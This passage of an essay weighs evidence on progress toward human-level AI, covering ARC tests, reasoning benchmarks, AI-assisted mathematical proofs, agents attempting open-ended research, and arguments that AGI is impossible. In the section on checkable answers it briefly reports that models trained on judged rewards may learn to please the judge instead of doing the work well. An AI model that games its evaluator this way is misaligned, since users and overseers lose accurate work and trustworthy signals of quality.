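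Another objection is that the games are too simple to represent the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests in this tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize concedes that its games are narrow. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal and an end. The work of a nurse or a plumber has neither of these simplifications. The games' narrowness limits what a score of 100% can prove, but they were just as narrow in March, when many people took scores below 1% as a sign of how far AI had to go.

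### Moving goalposts

ARC-AGI-1 went unsolved for about five years. AI systems took 16 months to reach 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3. In July the commentator Alberto extended the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and guessed that ARC-AGI-3 would be solved by the end of the year, which proved too cautious.

ARC Prize has prepared a harder test each time, which is easy to see as moving the goalposts. The foundation says it is measuring the gap that remains between AI and people, so the test has to change when the gap does. It also says it warned from the start that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that AGI had arrived. The publicity was less careful, and Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its title to the foundation.

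Chollet said in the spring that any rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize took the same view in September, in a post he reviewed before publication. It called GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in capabilities and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. I think this is a fair reading of the evidence. Little of Chollet's 2017 position remains, since deep networks have now done well on a test he helped design to expose their inability to handle the unfamiliar. His claim that they need a great deal of preparation first still stands.

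ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and Chen came second, 1.4 percentage points behind. As in the other contest, the entrants could not use commercial models. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

Faisal reports that the foundation wants to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is meant to test an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. That would be a bigger change than the previous two. At least some untrained people could solve the problems in the earlier tests on the spot, so a machine's failure suggested that it lacked an ability ordinary people have. If most people also fail ARC-AGI-4, a low score will be much weaker evidence of a difference between machines and people.

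## Mathematical reasoning and open-ended work

In September 2026 an AI system solved a problem about the motion of fluids that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years. Two years earlier, a team mostly from Apple had argued, using evidence from school arithmetic, that language models don't really reason and only imitate the steps they saw in training. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that theory, but it is still unclear how far success in mathematics carries over to work that nobody can check quickly.

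### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of over 8,000 school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Models did well on it by 2024, but the questions were public, so some of them had probably leaked into the training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on them.

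Changing the numbers in the questions lowered scores more than changing the names, which made little difference. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, which suggests that some of the originals were in their training data. For GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, the drop was negligible.

Scores also varied between the 50 sets of questions, by about 15 percentage points for one small model. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right. On sets of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of

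√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 4 percentage points,

and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

Adding irrelevant facts to the problems lowered scores much more. Every model did worse, with the largest drop over 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are slightly smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant fact, mostly didn't help.

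The models' scores also fell with each condition added to a problem. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version adds a third rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the total to $18.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns instead of reasoning. The kiwi result does look like a shortcut. School problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so using every number works well in training. But the researchers didn't test children, who learn from the same kind of problem. When Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to reading passages, people's scores fell too, though much less than the machines'.

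### Puzzles with thousands of moves

A second Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, 2025), tested models that reason in writing before they answer. It compared them with ordinary models from the same developers on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

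The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that the reasoning models had the same fundamental limits as the ordinary ones and only failed at larger sizes.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some of the puzzles had no solution, so models scored zero for not solving them. In its acknowledgements, an author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The other main objection concerned the length of the answers. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the fifteen-disc answer takes over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce, so a model could fail even if it knew the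 method perfectly.

That excuse doesn't cover the ten-disc puzzle, which needs only about 10,000 tokens. Small slips might, though. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete all 1,023 only

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%

of the time, and one that gets 99% right would almost never finish. A person working without a pencil would also go wrong somewhere. The test therefore measured how long the models could go without a mistake more than whether they understood the puzzle.

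### What AI has proved

The problem that fell in September concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. For a fluid that doesn't compress, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The equation is Newton's second law, with the acceleration of a small piece of fluid on the left and the forces on it, per unit of mass, on the right. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, but mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can still develop a singularity, a point where the velocity grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

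OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that a singularity can form in three dimensions. *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?* (Raj, 2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner. The fluid at its centre speeds up without limit, while the total energy stays finite.

The hard part is keeping the outside force smooth. It is easy to invent a flow that blows up and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually blows up too, so the result proves nothing interesting. In OpenAI's flow, the other terms in the equation become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

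The official Navier-Stokes prize problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. Two say that flows without an outside force always stay smooth. The other two say that flows can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved one of these last two. Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* incorrectly reported that the problem excludes outside forces, and so that the proof might not qualify. The result leaves open whether flows can also break down without an outside force.

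In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a famous 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a computer-checked version of the proof in Lean. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room it takes to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

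In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number can be from the true count. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Similar limits hold for all larger numbers. The first Lean proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

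OpenAI published solutions to 90 less famous problems from what Mowshowitz calls the top 500 open problems in mathematics. It used an average of about three hours of computing on each.

### What people contributed

Alpöge, a professional mathematician, guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He has said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Claude contributed more as the work went on.

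Mathematicians at OpenAI directed about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first one started. Translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

The origin of the idea is disputed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from Claude and from OpenAI's programming tool Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster writes that OpenAI's team used a similar approach and sent its first prompt only after the company had heard about the pair's work. OpenAI says it began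 its effort partly because of rumours about two of the prize problems. The company told Buckmaster that its model hadn't looked up user data, but he says it didn't answer when he asked whether it had trained on his Codex sessions.

This affects how much credit the machine deserves for the proof, though not whether the proof is right. Knowing that a problem is solvable, and roughly how, can save years of work.

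Whatever hints the agents had, they couldn't have copied a finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis or local smoothing from their training data, because there wasn't one. Human mathematicians also build proofs largely out of known techniques, so even if the models only recombined steps from existing mathematics, that would no longer distinguish imitating reasoning from doing it.

### Guessing an explanation

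Even a very hard proof might be weak evidence of general intelligence. Erik Larson, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, argued in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that success on narrow tasks does not bring human-level AI any closer. *Can Machines Have Common Sense?*, a review of the book in The New Atlantis, explains his reasons.

Larson starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. Induction generalises from many cases. Abduction guesses at an explanation. Someone who comes home to a wet kitchen floor may guess that the dishwasher has leaked, though no rule leads from wet floors to dishwashers and many other things could have caused the puddle.

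Larson's examples include Copernicus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun when the old theory still fitted much of the data. Another is a detective in an Edgar Allan Poe story, who works out from tufts of hair and a strange voice that the murderer was an orangutan.

Larson argues that early AI automated deduction and machine learning automated induction, but nobody knows how to program abduction, which people need all the time, even to understand an ambiguous sentence. He therefore doesn't see winning at Go as progress towards coping with a busy street, since Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see. Larson leaves open the possibility of human-level AI, but says it needs a major scientific breakthrough that nobody can foresee.

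The part of this argument about everyday reasoning has held up poorly. If understanding language takes abduction, language models have learned a good deal of it from examples, without anyone working out how to program it. MAI-DxO suggests diseases that would explain a patient's symptoms and orders tests to rule them out. In the ARC games, GPT-6 Astra guesses the hidden rules and checks its guesses.

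Larson's view of narrow tasks was reasonable in 2021, when the usual example was AlphaGo, which could only play Go. But Claude, which helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about almost anything.

His argument about Copernicus is stronger. Finding the right vortex took an inspired guess, by a person or a machine. But people had posed all three of the famous problems, and a proof establishes that a statement is true. None of the three proofs is a new theory about the world, like the one Copernicus found to explain what astronomers saw.

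In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, Timothy Lee gives a more recent reason to doubt that AI will produce such theories soon. He gave ChatGPT part of an essay he had never published. After nine paragraphs it named him as the author, but it couldn't explain how it had recognized him. It had evidently acquired a feel for his style in training. Lee argues that scientists acquire a similar feel for their data as they work, but a model's weights stop changing after training. From then on it has only its notes and a limited working memory, about a million tokens in leading models.

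This is a bigger handicap in a laboratory than in mathematics. A mathematician's notes can contain everything that matters to a proof, while a biologist may notice that a culture looks wrong before they can say why. Lee's objection also applies to a particular design, and he thinks the remedy may be a fundamentally different kind of network, or at least a new way of organising agents.

The New Atlantis's reviewer thinks Larson concedes too much by treating intelligence as a matter of logic. In the reviewer's example, a draught blows through the window and a coffee mug becomes a paperweight, so every other fact about the mug stops mattering. The reviewer thinks the hard part is seeing what is relevant. A chatbot could easily suggest using the mug, but recent experiments suggest that models have much more difficulty judging what matters over several days of work.

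### Answers that a machine can check

Mathematics and programming have an advantage that most work lacks, which is that a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. Suppose an agent has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem, and 10,000 agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

On average, ten of the 10,000 proofs will be correct, and a proof checker can pick them out. Without a checker, someone would have to find those ten among proofs that may all look plausible. Even an expert might not be able to tell whether a business plan or a history book is good.

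A checker also provides better rewards in training. When the rewards depend on the opinion of a person or another model, the system may learn to please the judge instead of doing the job well. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra does this. He writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that models remain remarkably bad at writing prose. These are one commentator's impressions, but they fit the explanation.

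Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, adds that mathematics, programming and weather forecasting all have plenty of training data and fast feedback. A test of a cancer treatment can take years because living things respond slowly, and a smarter researcher can't speed that up.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will change society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt.

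The gap matters for forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development. Suppose half the work of AI research is verifiable and AI makes that half 100 times faster, while the other half takes as long as before. The whole job then goes

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 2

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Nobody knows what the real share is, and if it were 99%, the job would go about 50 times as fast.

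### Six days to answer a research question

The best test of open-ended work so far comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes Bommasani and Narayanan. It took the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the findings online. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in a type of network that works on tables of data.

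For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired computers that kept crashing. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

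The agents also asked other AI programs to review their drafts. These reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit. One had no illustrations in its main text, compared with 15 in the human version.

The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. Conference grades are also unreliable. When one large conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But the machine-written papers were far from the borderline. The human authors had spent months on their papers, but the agents' short deadline was not the main problem, because both agents left more than half of their budget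 for the model unspent. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since. In their summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate. They released the reviews and many of the records so others could judge, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models.

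An experiment from October suggests that a task can be both verifiable and open-ended. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Although a computer could score every attempt, the agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Automatic scoring evidently isn't enough when each attempt is expensive and nobody knows which direction to try.

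OpenAI's own figures are uneven too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Programs are often easy to test, so these failures are another sign that verifiable tasks can still be hard.

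### How the forecasts fared

Early optimists about AI were badly wrong about how long it would take. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and his colleague Marvin Minsky expected AI to be largely solved within a generation. The New Atlantis quotes both as a warning, since more than two generations have passed. Musk's promises about robotaxis and Hinton's advice about radiologists were similarly overoptimistic.

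Forecasts of test scores have more often been too low than too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check, the median forecast was 40% and the best model got 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low.

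The errors grew in 2026. That October, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

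This is a poor record for sceptics, but benchmark forecasts are mostly about verifiable tasks, where AI has improved fastest. Revenue forecasts are a partial exception, because customers pay for all kinds of work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

Forecasts about open-ended work are harder to score, and the evidence so far is mixed. Before the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what would happen. Nearly all of those who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which was too pessimistic. But the median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of writing an acceptable paper, and neither agent wrote one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company aims to build an automated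 AI researcher by March 2028, which would be a larger test.

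## Arguments that human-level AI is mathematically impossible

A mathematical proof could show that human-level AI is impossible, which failed tests can't, but it would have to cover every method anyone might try. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues present a proof that they think rules out human-like AI for the foreseeable future. Landgrebe and Smith argued in their 2022 book that no computer will ever have human-level intelligence.

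### Learning to behave like a person

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. Dr. Ingenia has examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. A string of n ones and zeros describes the situation, and another string describes the behaviour. The task is to find a program within a fixed length limit that behaves enough like a person.

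The standard is very low. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, and people might show two of them in a given situation. A random choice would then be human-like 25% of the time, and the program has to satisfy

P(behaviour is human-like) ≥ 2/8 + ε.

The margin ε can shrink as the length n of a situation's description grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If ε is 1/n² and each situation takes 100 digits to describe, a score of 25.01% is enough. Dr. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time.

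Van Rooij and colleagues also give Dr. Ingenia data with no errors or irrelevant details, and allow any training method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They guarantee that a suitable program exists, because they accept that human thought is a form of computation. If the task is too hard under these conditions, they argue, it must be at least as hard for real engineers with messy data from the internet.

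The number of possible patterns of behaviour grows extremely fast with the number of facts that describe a situation. Suppose there are two facts, whether it is raining and whether you are late, and the only choice is whether to take an umbrella. There are four situations and 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, such as "take it only when it rains". With n facts there are 2ⁿ situations and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ patterns.

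| Yes-or-no facts | Situations | Patterns of yes-or-no behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10³⁰⁸ |

A search can be easy even when there are many possibilities. For example, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one number among a million. To show that Dr. Ingenia's task is hopeless, the proof has to rule out every such shortcut.

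### Intractability and reduction

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n². Otherwise the problem is intractable. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, a method that needs n² steps solves a problem of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 40 trillion years. A faster computer hardly helps with the second method, because adding one to n doubles the number of steps.

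It is extremely difficult to prove directly that no fast method exists, so researchers usually rely on a reduction. They show that a fast method for the new problem would also give them a fast method for an old problem that they already consider hard. Multiplication and squaring illustrate the idea. Because

a × b = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) ÷ 4,

anyone who can square numbers quickly can also multiply them quickly. For 7 × 5, the two squares are 144 and 4, and (144 − 4) ÷ 4 = 35. If someone proved that multiplication had to be slow, squaring would have to be slow too.

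Van Rooij and colleagues start from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of digits, each with a yes-or-no answer. Either some short, fast program correctly predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to work out which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

NP is the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. In sudoku, for example, a solution is easy to check but seems hard to find (Quanta Magazine, 2023). An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it, so calling an NP-hard problem "intractable" assumes they are right.

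Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could use it to train a program on pairs from the Perfect-vs-Chance source, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, and then test the program on 1,000 new pairs. Guessing would get about 500 right, give or take 16. If the program gets 600 right, a perfect short program must exist. If repeated attempts never beat guessing, there almost certainly isn't one. The learning method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which it can't do if that problem is intractable.

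Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest say of machine learning that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

### Guerzhoy's objection

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a gap in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the problem using examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including artificial ones unrelated to people. A method that learned human behaviour might be useless on artificial examples, in which case it couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Similarly, the multiplication trick needs a squaring method that works on every number the trick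 gives it. A method that worked only for even numbers would fail on 7 × 4, which needs the squares of 11 and 3.

Guerzhoy shows how serious the gap is by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so if the proof held, learning to label those photographs would also be intractable. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million ones and zeros to describe, which allows vastly more patterns than the last row of the table. Yet networks have been learning to label such pictures since 2012. The proof would also rule out the trivial task of learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

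The proof does show that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

Van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as settled in their later paper and don't discuss this objection. In Radboud University's press release *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij repeats that companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however much they spend on training.

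### Hard cases and human data

A problem is hard in the worst case if every method is slow, or fails, on at least some inputs. The inputs that matter in practice may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is a problem known as SAT, which is like drawing up a guest list under a set of rules. Suppose the rules are:

- Ann or Bob must come.
- If Ann comes, Cal must come.
- Bob and Cal can't both come.

If Ann stays away, Bob must come under the first rule, and Cal must then stay away under the third. This guest list satisfies all the rules. When each rule involves only two guests, every decision forces others in this way, and a fast method always works. A rule such as "Ann, Bob or Cal must come" still leaves a choice after Ann declines, and with enough such rules the choices multiply. The general problem is NP-hard, but this doesn't imply that a set of rules is hard to satisfy when each rule involves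 only two guests.

Human behaviour is also highly structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess. Every learning method is better suited to some patterns than to others, and it does well when the data contain those patterns. Photographs, for instance, show objects made of parts, and the design of the early ImageNet winners suited such images. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method could be suited to it.

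The best defence of the theorem is that people's behaviour may have no such limits. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, including ones designed to be unpredictable. For example, someone could encrypt a message with a secret key, and no learning method could predict the result without the key. But other people couldn't predict it either, so a machine that failed to do so wouldn't be below human level. Guerzhoy also suggests that people may only carry out procedures that are known, or close to known ones, and that these might be easier to learn if the data included the written intermediate steps.

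The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes too far in claiming that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI. It argues that the theory's results mainly concern deterministic methods that solve a problem in full generality, but this theorem also covers methods that use chance and succeed only occasionally. Complexity can also matter in practice. Encryption, for example, is secure only if breaking it is hard for ordinary keys, not just for a few unusual ones. Nobody has shown that learning from human behaviour is similarly hard in ordinary cases.

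### Children and evolution

If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would be hard to explain how children learn. A five-year-old has heard perhaps 60 million words and already behaves much like the people around them. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thought is computation and allow any method of producing the program, so they can't say that a child's learning is exempt because it isn't machine learning.

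They could reply that a child isn't starting from scratch, since evolution has already supplied a brain that is good at learning from people. This is true, but by saying so they would concede Guerzhoy's point. A learner with the right starting preferences can manage what a blind search can't, and the theorem doesn't show that engineers can't also find good preferences. Engineers can even study brains and human behaviour, which evolution couldn't.

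Evolution isn't a direct counterexample. It produced human behaviour without any human examples to imitate, which is a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's, and it took billions of years. Strictly speaking, no single success can contradict the theorem, which is about how the work grows over an endless range of problem sizes and sources. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to show that a particular engineering problem is out of reach.

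### What the theorem predicts

If the argument worked, it would apply to every way of learning from human behaviour, not just deep learning. It wouldn't support the claim that no computer can close the gap with people, because it assumes that a suitable program exists. The argument is also about resembling people, which isn't the same as matching their abilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of the ARC games in fewer moves than the median person, which is a difference from how people play but not a lack of ability.

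The theorem alone sets no observable limit, because it doesn't establish the problem size at which the work becomes impractical. For n = 10,000, a method that needs 2 to the power of n/1,000 steps takes only 1,024 steps, even though it counts as intractable, while a method that needs n¹⁰ steps counts as tractable but takes 10⁴⁰. The forecast about the next few decades therefore needs evidence from outside the proof.

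Van Rooij and colleagues make a testable prediction that AI systems will look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, and that their errors can't be kept small. This fits much of the early evidence, such as image networks that relied on texture instead of shape. It fits the later evidence less well, because systems have passed several tests that critics designed to expose them. The prediction is also hard to refute, since they tell anyone who finds a system very human-like that "you are not testing it critically enough".

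Their claim that existing systems don't meet the theorem's low standard is harder to defend. Someone guessing the next word of a text at random from a list of 50,000 would be right once in 50,000 attempts, and language models do far better. Van Rooij and Guest allow for success on "well-circumscribed tasks", but a conversation about any topic the user chooses is hardly well-circumscribed.

### Minds as complex systems

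Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject the assumption that thought is computation. They argue that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to reproduce the workings of the human brain and nervous system in software. That would take a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. They say no such model is possible for a complex system like the brain, and conclude that AGI is impossible. Their argument is about whether the necessary mathematics exists, unlike Denning's argument about tacit knowledge, which was about what people can put into a computer.

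Their conclusion would support the strongest claim, that no computer can match people. They think this will remain impossible with future technology, and they expect faster computers to make no difference. They think even a crow's general cognitive ability is impossible to engineer.

Simon (2023), in a review of the book, lists seven features of the systems it describes. One is a steady supply of energy, which keeps the system from settling down the way a cooling cup of coffee does. Another is a constantly changing boundary with the surroundings. A third is chaos, meaning that tiny differences at the start can lead to large ones later. If an error of one part in a million doubles at every step, it is about as large as the quantity itself after 20 steps. Halving the initial error extends the forecast by only one step.

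Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because a perpetual motion machine would break a well-tested law of physics, while much of their evidence is that nobody knows how to model such systems. They write that success would require mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought this impossible. This is good evidence that the problem is very hard, but it isn't a proof like the one for the halting problem, which shows that no program can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith don't rule out other kinds of theory.

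### Predicting a brain and matching its abilities

AI might be able to match what a brain does even if nobody can model the brain exactly. Simon notes that most complex systems can't be solved exactly, including three bodies that attract each other by gravity. Scientists use approximations instead, which only need to be good enough for their purpose. In *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that models can never fully capture the climate or the brain. But a climate model can be useful without predicting whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2050.

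Matching a person's abilities requires much less than predicting what they will say. Imagine a simulation of Ann's brain that is accurate except for one tiny error. Because of chaos, the simulated Ann will soon say different things from the real one. But the real Ann might also have said different things if she had drunk one more sip of coffee that morning, and she would have been just as intelligent. So a model can fail completely to predict what a person will say next and still say something equally sensible.

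AGI may not require a model of the brain. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold, and driverless taxis get around cities without imitating a driver's neurons. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to AGI and reject them, partly because a machine with general ability would have to cope with a world full of complex systems. But people cope with that world without a complete mathematical model of it. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that people don't do it by computing. Even if that is true, they would still have to show that no computation can get equally good results.

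Their argument about data is better. Conversations depend on settings that keep changing, so they think nobody can collect a representative sample to train a network on. This is an extreme version of the problem of distribution shift, and it doesn't depend on the assumption that a machine has to predict anyone exactly. It also led them to a forecast that others can check. Their book's chapter "Why machines will not master human language" has a section on why conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Language models now converse about almost anything, even though every conversation is new, so their training data evidently doesn't have to be that strictly representative. The models still misjudge what users want, but the book's forecast was much more pessimistic.

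In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said more specifically that machine learning can beat people in confined settings with fixed rules but can't discover the rules of an arbitrary activity in an open environment. City streets are fairly open, and driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes on them than human drivers, though they still have trouble around roadworks and school buses. The forecast about crows has held up better. A crow can find food, build a nest and avoid predators in places it has never seen before, and as of December 2026 no robot has comparable all-round skill. A robot that did would refute Landgrebe and Smith even if it couldn't use language.
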